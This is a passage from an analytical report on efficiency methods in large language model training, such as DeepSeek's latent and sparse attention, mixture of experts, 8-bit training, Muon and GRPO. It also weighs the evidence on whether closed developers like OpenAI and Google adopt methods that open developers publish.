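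| Type of attention, at DeepSeek-V3's dimensions | Stored numbers per token and layer | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32,768 | 512 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2,048 | 32 GB |
| Latent | 576 | 9 GB |
| Multi-query | 256 | 4 GB |

DeepSeek's method reduces memory use 57-fold compared with standard attention. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the same figure. But large open models such as Llama 3 already used grouped-query attention with eight groups, and the reduction compared with that is about 3.6-fold. Multi-query attention needs even less memory, so the case for DeepSeek's method depends on quality. DeepSeek says its method performs comparably to standard attention.

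Latent attention also takes more engineering. *Virtual Head Attention* points out that the method needs custom kernels (the low-level programs that run on the chip) and a non-standard inference pipeline. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) aims to make adoption easier by fitting latent attention to models trained without it. Latent attention mainly saves memory during inference and does little to reduce the FLOP needed for training.

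### Sparse attention: fewer tokens to compare

Even with a smaller cache, the model still compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so reasoning at length or working through a large collection of documents takes a lot of compute. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the others. OpenAI's researchers published a version in 2019 that chose those tokens by a fixed pattern.

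DeepSeek's version picks them afresh for every token. DeepSeek introduced it in V3.2 and combined it with further compression in its 2026 models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes the procedure:

1. The layer merges the stored data into one entry for every four tokens, using learned weights. A text of a million tokens then has 250,000 entries.
2. A small additional network, the indexer, scores each entry for its relevance to the current token.
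3. The software keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores (512 in V4-Flash), and the attention heads use only those, along with the 128 most recent tokens in uncompressed form.

The indexer's score for entry s and current token t is

I(t, s) = Σ w(t, h) × max(0, q(t, h) · k(s))

Here k(s) is a short key for the entry, q(t, h) is the query of the indexer's head h, and w(t, h) is the weight the model gives that head for this token. The sum runs over 64 heads. The indexer still scores all 250,000 entries, so its work also grows with the square of the length, but each comparison takes little compute because the keys are short and the arithmetic uses four bits per number. The main attention heads then work on about 0.4% of the entries. These layers alternate with others that merge 128 tokens into one entry and use all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries.

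DeepSeek estimates that for a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed, even though it uses more parameters for each token. Its estimates for V4-Flash are 10% of the FLOP and 7% of the cache. The savings are smaller on short texts, where attention accounts for less of the computation. DeepSeek trained both models with full attention at first and switched to sparse attention only when the training texts reached 64,000 tokens.

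*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates the compute-equivalent gain of sparse attention at 4.8 to 7. The upper figure comes from combining two speed-ups that DeepSeek's researchers reported for an earlier design, ninefold when the model processes text and sixfold when training works backwards through the layers to adjust the parameters. Both speed-ups are for the attention step on long texts, so a full training run that consists mostly of shorter texts would gain much less.

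### Mixture of experts: fewer parameters per token

After attention, each layer passes the token through a feed-forward network. These networks together hold most of the model's parameters, and a dense model uses all of them for every token. A mixture of experts divides the network into many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. In DeepSeek-V3, 58 of the 61 layers have 256 such experts plus one shared expert that processes every token. A component called the router gives each of the 256 a score between 0 and 1 for the token and selects the eight highest-scoring experts. The layer then adds their outputs, weighted by score, to that of the shared expert.

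Each expert has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 parameters, or about 44 million. The 257 experts in a layer have 11.3 billion, which matches the count in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). Across 58 layers, the experts make up 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token passes through nine experts per layer, which use about 23 billion parameters across the 58 layers. Attention and the rest of the model bring the active parameters to 37 billion.

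Training FLOP depends on the active parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 to train on the same tokens, but this overstates the gain because a dense model could match DeepSeek-V3 with far fewer parameters. Sanderson and colleagues cite two better comparisons. DeepSeek's researchers reported that an early model with 16 billion parameters matched Meta's dense Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a 2.5-fold gain. Google's Switch Transformer trained about seven times as fast as a dense model that used the same FLOP per token.

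The basic idea dates from 1991, and Google's researchers applied it to large language models from 2017 onwards. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, added the shared expert, and changed how the router spreads the work. Without correction, a router tends to send too much of the work to a few experts, and the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective to prevent this, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, which the router adds to that expert's score only when selecting experts. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones by the same amount.

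Suppose expert A scores 0.62 for a token, expert B scores 0.60, and only one can be chosen. If A has received too many tokens for the past 30 steps, its bias has fallen by 0.03. A's adjusted score is then 0.59, so the token goes to B. The weight on B's output still depends on its original score, so the bias affects only which expert is chosen. DeepSeek also kept a penalty, but set it so low that it only prevents extreme imbalance.

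A mixture of experts saves arithmetic but needs a lot of memory, because the chips must hold every parameter, including those a given token does not use. At 16 bits each, DeepSeek-V3's parameters fill about 1,250 gigabytes. DeepSeek generated the model's answers on units of at least 320 chips, so the design suits companies with many chips and enough users to keep them busy. Training can also become unstable. DeepSeek reported no serious trouble with V3, but V4's training error repeatedly jumped, and the company traced the jumps to the expert layers. In response, it chose experts using a slightly older copy of the router's parameters. This made training about 20% slower while in use, so the software turned it on only after a jump.

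### Hiding communication and using smaller numbers

The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips in every layer. This was a particular problem for DeepSeek because it used the H800, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market with slower links than the H100 to comply with the 2022 rule's limit on interconnect speed. DeepSeek found that moving tokens between machines would take about as long as the computation. It spread each layer's experts over eight machines and allowed each token to visit at most four of them. It also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that processes two batches at once, so that one batch's tokens can travel while the chips compute the other. However, 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip handled communication and were unavailable for computation.

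The V4 report describes a further step, which is to split the experts into small groups and start on each group as soon as its tokens arrive. DeepSeek measured ordinary inference running 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with software that does not overlap the two tasks, and says the method works on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. It calculates that a link speed of 1 gigabyte per second is enough for every 6.1 TFLOP/s of computing speed, and that faster links bring little benefit. Such software weakens any control that works by slowing the links between chips, as the 2022 rule partly did.

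DeepSeek also trained V3 with 8-bit numbers, while most developers used 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed of matrix multiplications, and it also reduces memory use and traffic between chips. But eight bits can represent at most 256 values. If the software scales a whole table of numbers to fit its largest entry, many small entries round to zero. DeepSeek instead scaled the numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the data passing through the model and in blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights.

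Rounding errors also build up when the chip adds many products together. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, the H800's limited precision led to errors of up to nearly 2%, so DeepSeek moved the running total to more precise storage after every 128 terms. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision. Nvidia's software and several research groups had used 8-bit training before, but DeepSeek says it was the first to show that the method works in an extremely large model. In its own tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

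An 8-bit multiplication counts as one FLOP, just as a 16-bit one does, so using 8-bit numbers doesn't change the FLOP count even when it shortens the run. V4 uses only four bits for the experts' weights. For now this saves memory but not time, because current chips do not multiply these numbers any faster. DeepSeek thinks future chips could be a third more efficient at it.

### What DeepSeek-V3's training figures include

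DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours to train V3, of which 2.664 million went to pre-training, 119,000 to teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 to post-training. Pre-training took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the whole run would cost $5.576 million.

The arithmetic supports these numbers, at least for the final run, though Sanderson and colleagues mention that some people doubt them. If pre-training took 3.3e24 FLOP and 2.664 million GPU-hours, each chip sustained about 3.4e14 FLOP per second. That is roughly a third of its rated 16-bit speed and a little below the round figure of 4e14 used earlier.

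The same paper compares V3 with Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, 11 times V3's chip-hours. The paper treats this ratio as a rough estimate of V3's compute-equivalent gain, noting that the chips and many of the methods differed. Meta trained its model on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Dion* (2025), a paper on optimisers. The rule of thumb then gives 3.8e25 FLOP, which also works out at about 3.4e14 FLOP per second for each chip.

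DeepSeek therefore got no more arithmetic out of a chip than Meta did. Nearly all of the difference comes from DeepSeek using 37 billion parameters per token, compared with Meta's 405 billion. The 8-bit numbers and careful scheduling seem to have only offset DeepSeek's slower links and the extra traffic between experts. The comparison does not show how much of V3's performance came from its architecture and how much from its training data.

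DeepSeek states that its figures exclude earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The dollar figure is an assumed rental cost, so it also excludes salaries and does not reflect what DeepSeek paid for its cluster. V3's post-training used examples from one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, and the 5,000 hours are presumably too few to include training that model. If the final run took the same share of research spending as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, about 10% to 23%, DeepSeek's total would have been $25 million to $58 million. That is only a guess, but it is a better guide to what it takes to compete with DeepSeek than the cost of one successful run.

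### Muon: more learning from each training step

An optimiser is the part of the training software that sets how the parameters change after each step. Most developers have used AdamW. For every parameter, it keeps a running average of the recent gradients (the directions that would reduce the error) and another of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the change. Muon works on a whole table of parameters at once and keeps only the average of the gradients. This halves the memory the optimiser needs, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) points out.

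Muon then orthogonalises the update. Any matrix M can be written as

M = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the update in each direction. A few directions usually dominate. If the strengths are 10 and 0.1, for example, the update changes the model almost entirely in one direction, and the model learns little from the other. Muon replaces M with approximately U Vᵀ, which sets every strength to 1.

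Calculating U and V exactly would take too long, so the software repeats a short series of matrix multiplications that pushes each strength s towards 1. DeepSeek's version first scales M so that no strength exceeds 1, then applies this formula eight times:

s → 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. In later rounds it jumps between about 0.7 and 1.1, so DeepSeek uses a gentler formula for the last two rounds to bring it close to 1.

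Muon came from outside the large developers. In *Muon* (2024), Jordan, Jin and colleagues published it with code and used it to beat, by a factor of 1.35, the speed record for training a model to the level of the smallest GPT-2. The Chinese company Moonshot then adapted it for large models in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), adding weight decay, which keeps the parameters from growing too large, and adjusting the size of the updates for each table of parameters. Its researchers found that Muon needed 51.9% as much FLOP as AdamW to reach the same error, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.93. They also used it to train Moonlight, a mixture of experts with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

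Muon has the clearest independent support of the methods described here. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) reports that it reached any given error with 48% to 52% of AdamW's FLOP. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), Essential AI tested models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. Each needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon to reach one particular level of error. Muon also kept an advantage when each step processed more data, which is how developers use more chips on a run.

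The overhead of each step is still uncertain for larger models. *Dion* argues that an earlier estimate of 0.5% extra computation for a model like Llama 3.1 405B was too low, because Moonshot's software repeats some of the work on many chips. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which presents a faster way to orthogonalise the updates, also says that the overhead grows quickly with model size. A developer could therefore halve the theoretical FLOP but save less than half the training time.

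Chinese developers have adopted Muon anyway. In less than two years, it spread from the small group that set a speed record with it to Moonshot, and then to Moonshot's competitors DeepSeek and Z.ai. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that Moonshot's two changes were used in its own Kimi K2 and in DeepSeek-V4, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 with the optimiser. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, DeepSeek also orthogonalised the updates to each attention head separately, which it says works better than treating all the heads as one table. The model has large new lookup tables for short sequences of tokens, which DeepSeek updated with a related method that stores only one average, because AdamW's two would have needed too much memory.

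### Group relative policy optimisation: reinforcement learning without a second model

Reinforcement learning compares the reward for each answer with a baseline, because a correct answer to an easy problem should change the model less than a correct answer to a hard one. The usual method, proximal policy optimisation (OpenAI, 2017), gets this baseline by training a second model to predict the reward. This value model is often as large as the model being trained.

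DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in its DeepSeekMath paper in 2024 and used it on a larger scale for R1. The software generates several answers to the same problem and compares them with each other. *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the formula for the advantage, the number that decides how strongly to encourage or discourage an answer:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

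Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The software makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and limits how much the model can change in one step. A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one of the four is correct, its advantage rises to 1.73 and the others get −0.58.

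Doing without a value model saves memory. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the chips have to hold two copies of the model, the one being trained and a fixed reference copy, instead of three. The developer also doesn't have to train the value model.

Researchers outside DeepSeek have used the method widely and found several weaknesses. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains that if all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The compute used to generate that group is then wasted. *OR Else* (2026) says the estimates depend on the size of the group and on how the software calculates the standard deviation, and cites a finding that the original formula can favour longer answers, which take more compute to generate. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team published a variant that limits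 the change to each answer as a whole instead of token by token, to make training more stable for mixture-of-experts models.

DeepSeek still used GRPO for V4 in 2026. The company trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model. GRPO more clearly saves memory than overall compute, because developers usually generate many more answers per problem than they would with a value model. The additional answers could use more compute than the value model would have where generating answers already dominates post-training, as Morrison and colleagues found with Olmo 3's larger reasoning model.

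## Evidence that closed developers adopt open innovations

The second premise is that closed developers can and do adopt published innovations. There is little doubt that they can, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers and have the chips to test the methods in them. It is harder to establish which of these methods they use, because companies that keep their training methods private rarely say which ones they borrowed.

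OpenAI and Google have, however, given away some smaller models and published reports describing them. The citations in these reports show a good deal of borrowing, mostly from universities, small open groups and older Google papers. None of the designs they describe clearly uses a method invented by DeepSeek or any other current Chinese laboratory.

### Grades of evidence

Some evidence of adoption is much better than the rest. In descending order:

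1. A developer states that it used a method and cites the source. If the statement is honest, it settles both that the developer used the method and where the method came from.
2. A closed developer releases a model's weights and code, and outsiders inspect them. Inspection reveals the architecture whatever the developer says about it. It does not reveal where an idea came from, and the weights give little sign of which optimiser or reinforcement learning algorithm produced them.
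3. Someone inside a closed company describes what it does. Insiders know the answer, but they choose what to tell and may gain from it.
4. A company hires a method's inventor or uses software that includes the method. This makes adoption easier, but adoption may not follow.
5. A closed developer's model resembles an open one.

Resemblance alone can wrongly suggest that a closed developer learned from an open one. Half of the layers in OpenAI's gpt-oss models use sliding-window attention, in which each token draws only on the most recent tokens. In *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, the researcher Sebastian Raschka attributed the technique to the 2020 Longformer paper and said the French company Mistral later popularized it. But he was surprised to find a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, also from 2020, which followed earlier work by OpenAI.

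A developer can also use a published method without adopting it from the publication. Laboratories with similar goals and hardware often arrive at similar solutions, and a closed developer may have found one long before anyone published it. Establishing adoption requires evidence that the method was public before the developer used it, and preferably that the developer acknowledges the source.

A developer can also build on another developer's weights. DeepSeek did this openly when it trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of R1, and it did not need to know how Alibaba had trained the originals. The 32-billion-parameter version kept Qwen's architecture, without DeepSeek's latent attention. It scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1, according to figures that Epoch AI collected.

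A company can do the same without telling anyone. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss both come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which, as Raschka notes, allows distillation and commercial use without restriction. If a company sold a closed coding assistant built on a Chinese model, that would be evidence that open weights are good enough to sell, and the company would have avoided the cost of pre-training. But the product would not be evidence that a frontier developer had adopted a method or could train its next model more cheaply.

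### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that the company released on 5 August 2025, its first with open weights since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. OpenAI cites a paper, a blog post or a technical specification for each of the main components:

| Component | Originator | Year |
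|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts in large language models | Google | 2017 |
| Alternating full and sliding-window attention | OpenAI | 2019 |
| RMSNorm | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich | 2019 |
| SwiGLU | Google | 2020 |
| Rotary position embedding | Zhuiyi | 2021 |
| FlashAttention | Stanford and the University at Buffalo | 2022 |
| Grouped-query attention | Google | 2023 |
| YaRN | Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva | 2023 |
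| Attention sinks | Evan Miller; researchers at MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and Nvidia | 2023 |
| MXFP4 number format | Open Compute Project, an industry body | 2023 |

RMSNorm keeps the numbers passing through the model within a stable range, with less computation than the method it replaced. SwiGLU is a feed-forward network in which one set of outputs scales another. FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation to run faster and use less memory. YaRN adjusts the angles used in rotary position embedding so that the model can handle longer texts, here up to 131,072 tokens. MXFP4 stores the experts' weights at 4.25 bits each, which lets the larger model fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

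Attention sinks solve a small problem in the attention step. The weights on earlier tokens normally have to add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when nothing is relevant. OpenAI adds a learned number b for each head:

weight(i) = exp(s(i)) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(s(j)))

Here s(i) is the score of token i. If there are only two earlier tokens and both score −3, each gets a weight of 0.5 without the extra term. With the term included and b set to 0, each gets about 0.045, so they contribute very little to the head's output. Miller proposed adding a 1 to the denominator in a blog post, which is the same as setting b to 0. The university and company researchers kept a few tokens from the start of the text for the heads to attend to. OpenAI describes its version as similar to both, so it adapted the idea rather than copying it.

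Four of the ten components (RMSNorm, FlashAttention, YaRN and attention sinks) count as feedback because academics or open developers published them first. Rotary position embedding is a fifth if Zhuiyi counts as open. Google, a closed developer, published three others, and OpenAI developed one itself. The borrowing could also be fairly quick, since OpenAI had YaRN and attention sinks, both from 2023, in a finished model within about two years. It may have used them sooner elsewhere, because the card shows only the latest date by which it could have adopted them.

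Open developers also helped show that components they did not invent work in large models. Rotary position embedding appeared in 2021 but became common only after Meta used it in the first Llama model in 2023, according to Raschka. Meta also used Google's grouped-query attention in the largest Llama 2 model and then, Raschka writes, in all the main sizes of Llama 3. Testing whether a method still works in a large model is especially expensive, and Meta publicly showed that both of these do. OpenAI may have run its own tests too, but it did not have to start from small academic experiments.

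The PDF version of the card lists 33 references, none of them from DeepSeek. The architecture also differs from DeepSeek's where DeepSeek made its own changes. In most layers, DeepSeek-V3 uses one shared expert and many narrow ones, each 2,048 numbers wide in a model 7,168 wide. Gpt-oss has no shared experts, and each of its experts is as wide as the model itself, at 2,880. Raschka found this surprising because recent developments had favoured more and smaller experts.

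One remaining similarity is that the larger gpt-oss model and DeepSeek-V3 select the same fraction of their experts for each token (4 of 128 and 8 of 256). Alibaba's Qwen3 selects twice that fraction. OpenAI could have learned from DeepSeek that a model can use so few of its experts at a time, or it could have discovered this independently.

Gpt-oss also uses grouped-query attention, not DeepSeek's latent attention. OpenAI had less to gain from latent attention than one might think. With standard attention, the larger model's 64 heads would store 8,192 numbers per token in each layer. Grouping them reduces that to 1,024, and in half of the 36 layers the window limits the cache to 128 tokens. At two bytes per number, the cache for a text of the maximum length works out as follows:

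| Attention in gpt-oss-120b | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard in every layer | 77 GB |
| Grouped-query in every layer | 9.7 GB |
| Grouped-query, with a window in half the layers | 4.8 GB |

Two older American methods together shrink the model's cache by a factor of 16. On long texts, it stores an average of about 512 numbers per token in each layer, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V3's 576. DeepSeek's model is much larger, however, and all its layers can draw on the whole text. A company with a cache this small might reasonably decide that latent attention was not worth the custom software it needs. This does not explain what OpenAI chose for its larger models, where the cache is a bigger problem.

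Raschka also compared the smaller gpt-oss model with a Qwen3 model of similar size, which Alibaba had released three months earlier. He found the components very similar apart from the sliding window. The main components the two models share all appeared between 2017 and 2023, so both companies could have taken them from the same papers, and the similarity does not establish that OpenAI followed Alibaba. Raschka speculated that leading models look alike because employees move between laboratories, because nobody has found anything better than the transformer, and because most gains come from data and changes in training.

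The test results are consistent with that last explanation. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the larger model scored 80.1%, while OpenAI's closed o4-mini scored 81.4%. So a model whose main components were already public came close to a closed one on this test. The card has a few sentences on the data and reinforcement learning behind that result.

### Google's Gemma 4

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which Google DeepMind published in July, describes Google's latest open-weight models, which have between 2.3 and 31 billion parameters. Like gpt-oss, they use RMSNorm and rotary position embedding, so two closed developers have documented using both. Gemma 4 also normalises the queries and keys before comparing them, a technique Henry and colleagues proposed in 2020. Google spread the optimiser's stored numbers over many chips using its own implementation of ZeRO-3,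 a method Microsoft developed.

Google cites a 1991 paper for mixture of experts, which does not show whose modern version it followed. Only one of the five models is a mixture of experts. The largest is dense, with 31 billion parameters, all of them active. Raters in blind comparisons on the Arena website scored it at 1451 on 19 June 2026, close to the 1456 of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and 49 billion active. The margins of error overlap. Google reached that level without DeepSeek's architecture, although the scores measure which answers people prefer, not how well a model handles long or difficult work.

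The larger Gemma models have another way of shrinking the key-value cache. Five out of every six layers use a sliding window. The sixth attends to the whole text, and in those layers the software reuses the keys as values, so it no longer needs to store two complete lists of numbers. It applies rotary position embedding to only a quarter of each key. Google says the two changes together reduce the cache in these layers by 37.5%. That is the saving one would expect if the software stored one complete list plus a rotated copy of a quarter of it:

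1 − (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375

DeepSeek's latent attention also keeps position information separate, so that one stored vector can serve for both keys and values. DeepSeek published it in 2024, early enough to have influenced Google. But Google cites Barbero and colleagues (2025) for the partial rotation and Kayyam and colleagues (2026) for the reuse of keys as values, so the resemblance is the only evidence that Google drew on DeepSeek's work.

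The second of those citations is hard to interpret. Raschka added Gemma 4 to a comparison of architectures on 2 April 2026, so a paper from 2026 could have come out at most three months before the models, and Google had to settle their architecture before training them. Google may have found the method independently and cited the paper out of courtesy, or it may have known of the work before publication.

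The same caution applies to multi-token prediction, because methods with similar names can have different origins. Meta and DeepSeek both published versions in 2024. Gemma 4 has a small additional network that predicts several tokens ahead for the main model to check, but Google cites Li and colleagues (2024) for its design.

Some of what Google adopted matters only to people who download its Gemma models. Google offers compressed versions of the weights in formats chosen partly to suit llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. Here a closed developer is following an open project, but there's no reason to think that doing so made Google's closed Gemini models cheaper to train. Google cites OpenAI, another closed developer, for Gemma's "thinking mode", in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

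### From the released models to the closed ones

OpenAI and Google both say their open models share technology with their closed ones. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning "similar" to what it used for o3, its closed reasoning model. It also extended GPT-4o's tokeniser and reused that model's filters for dangerous material in the training data. Two Google DeepMind managers wrote that Gemma 4 came from "the same world-class research and technology as Gemini 3", as quoted in Verdict's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open AI models for diverse hardware use*.

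That sentence is advertising and names no methods. Google's technical report is more specific. Gemma 4 uses the same tokeniser as Gemini, and Google trained the larger Gemma 4 models with a technique described in its Gemini report. When some chips fail, the technique lets a training run continue on fewer chips after a delay of seconds rather than many minutes.

These links are strongest for training software. A company with a fast way to run attention or divide the optimiser's memory has little reason to train its most expensive models with a slower one. OpenAI therefore probably uses FlashAttention in its closed training runs on Nvidia chips, or has replaced it with something better. The case is weaker for Google, which trained Gemma 4 on its own TPU chips and cannot simply reuse software written for Nvidia's.

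Architecture depends more on a model's intended use. Google optimised the larger Gemma models to run on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smallest to run on phones. A dense model can make sense under those limits, because a mixture of experts has to keep its idle parameters in memory too. A developer that runs its models on thousands of chips in its own data centres may choose a different architecture. OpenAI also designed its larger open-weight model to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so its use of MXFP4 there is weak evidence of how it stores the weights of its flagship models.

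A company with a valuable secret would leave it out of a model that anyone can download and inspect. Raschka saw nothing novel in gpt-oss at first glance, which is what one would expect whether OpenAI had no secret architecture or was withholding one. If a published method appears in a released model, its developer clearly knows how to use it and has probably considered it for its closed models. The method's absence is much weaker evidence about its closed models, because the developer might have rejected it, not got round to it, or replaced it with something it did not want to reveal.

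Post-training remains mostly undisclosed even for the released models. *Gemma* (2024), the first report in the series, says that Google trained the reward model, which scores answers, "similarly to Gemini", using people's choices between pairs of answers. It also says that Google used "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm" but does not explain what was new about it.

### Amodei's prediction

In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, predicted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that US and Chinese laboratories would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency innovations to models costing billions of dollars. He added the qualification "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them".

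He also wrote that American companies would soon achieve similar cost reductions, but that "they won't do this by copying DeepSeek". He argued that they were already reducing costs at the usual rate. The two statements are compatible if the companies make most of their progress themselves and occasionally adopt a method they lack. Together, though, they are almost impossible to test, because a closed laboratory found to be using latent attention might have adopted it from DeepSeek or already had it.

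Amodei used a rough calculation to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was nothing out of the ordinary. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, so by the end of 2024, matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost a third or a quarter as much as those models had. He judged V3 to be worse by another factor of about two, which made a cost about eight times lower normal. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Sonnet. If that means $30 million, DeepSeek's $5.6 million was about five times less, a smaller reduction than the eightfold one he would have expected.

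The calculation depends on Amodei's guess at the trend, a competitor's judgement of quality, and a cost for which Anthropic has not published an exact figure. It also concerns the model as a whole, and a model can be on trend overall but still contain methods that nobody else has. Amodei thought this one did. He called some of DeepSeek's engineering innovations "genuine and impressive", and singled out its management of the key-value cache and its use of mixture of experts, which it had pushed further than before. He added that Anthropic had taken notice of V3 when it came out. This is good evidence that a closed laboratory studied DeepSeek's methods, but not that it used them.

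Amodei runs a closed laboratory, and saying that DeepSeek's gains were ordinary could reassure its investors that a cheaper competitor had not overtaken it. He also wrote the essay to defend chip controls, which he wanted to strengthen, and saying that everyone would share the gains supported that case. His praise for DeepSeek's engineers is more credible because it served neither purpose.

His condition also matters to the argument about the controls. American companies' use of a method DeepSeek published counts as feedback only if they didn't already have it. If they already had it in secret, its publication only narrowed their lead.

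The open-weight models released since the essay neither confirm nor refute the prediction. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released about six months after the essay, and Google's Gemma 4, released by April 2026, don't use latent attention. But Amodei was writing about models that cost billions. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips.

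In April 2026, Epoch AI argued more generally that companies with a lot of compute can copy those with little, most easily when the smaller companies publish their models. It noted that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature. This is a sensible inference from incentives and habits, but Epoch AI cited no documented case of a closed developer taking a method from DeepSeek. It also observed that frontier developers may prefer proven recipes, which suggests that they might be slow to adopt a competitor's methods.

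### Hiring and shared software

Researchers also take know-how with them when they change employers. Amodei and some of his co-founders did their early work on scaling laws at OpenAI before they started Anthropic, so the two companies had much of their early knowledge in common without having to copy it from papers. Researchers who move from open developers or universities to closed developers bring knowledge in the same way. Epoch AI reports that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while junior researchers at DeepSeek earn the equivalent of $100,000 to $200,000. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI guesses that pay is part of the reason most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

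Whether a closed developer has hired the inventor of a published method is poor evidence of whether it uses that method. An optimiser's inventor might join a company and work on something else, and a company can use the optimiser without employing anyone who helped to develop it. Hiring inventors is still valuable because they know things that papers leave out, such as which variations failed and which settings cause trouble at scale.

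Shared software is slightly better evidence, because developers use it every day. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with PyTorch, which Meta developed and made open source, and wrote its fastest routines in Triton, an open-source language that began as university research. Such tools make other published methods easier to adopt. Once someone has written a fast open-source version of a new attention step, any laboratory that uses the same tools can try it in days. But the tools are so common that their use is almost no evidence of which methods a developer kept after trying them.

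### Method by method

The second premise holds for published methods as a group. Closed developers have adopted these methods, acknowledged doing so, and used them to build models that perform nearly as well as some of their closed ones. The premise is plausible but undocumented for the methods DeepSeek invented. In the table, "probable" means that a closed developer has used the method in a released model and has no obvious reason to avoid it in closed ones.

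| Method | In gpt-oss and Gemma 4 | In OpenAI's and Google's closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embedding | Documented in both | Probable |
| RMSNorm | Documented in both | Probable |
| Mixture of experts | Documented in both | Probable |
| Grouped-query attention | Documented in gpt-oss | Probable at OpenAI |
| FlashAttention | Documented in gpt-oss | Probable at OpenAI |
| ZeRO-3 | Documented in Gemma 4 | Probable at Google |
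| YaRN and attention sinks | Documented in gpt-oss | Unknown |
| DeepSeek's shared experts | Absent from gpt-oss | Unknown |
| Latent attention | Absent from both | Unknown |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | Absent from both | Unknown |
| Muon | Not stated for gpt-oss | Unknown |
| Group relative policy optimisation | Not stated for gpt-oss | Unknown |

YaRN and attention sinks are in the unknown group because both mainly help with long texts, which a developer with more compute may be able to handle in other ways, such as training on long texts from an earlier stage instead of extending the model's context window afterwards.

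Of the open innovations that closed developers may or may not have adopted, Muon would be the easiest to adopt unnoticed. It replaces the optimiser, one part of the training software, without changing the model's architecture, and its code is public. Moonshot reported that Muon roughly halves the FLOP needed for training, though some independent tests have found a smaller saving. A closed developer would therefore have good reason to at least test it. OpenAI does not say which optimiser it used for gpt-oss, and a good one of its own could have made Muon unnecessary.

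There is less reason to expect that closed developers have adopted group relative policy optimisation. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, four months before R1 made DeepSeek's method widely known, so it already had a way to train reasoning models at scale. DeepSeek's method mainly saves the memory that a second model would take up, which matters most to a developer short of chips.

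## How closed developers' advances reach open developers

Open methods help closed developers keep their lead only if open developers do not learn more from them in return. Know-how can reach an open developer through four channels:

| Channel | What the open developer gets | What it does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | The method, as far as the paper describes it | Training data and most failed experiments |
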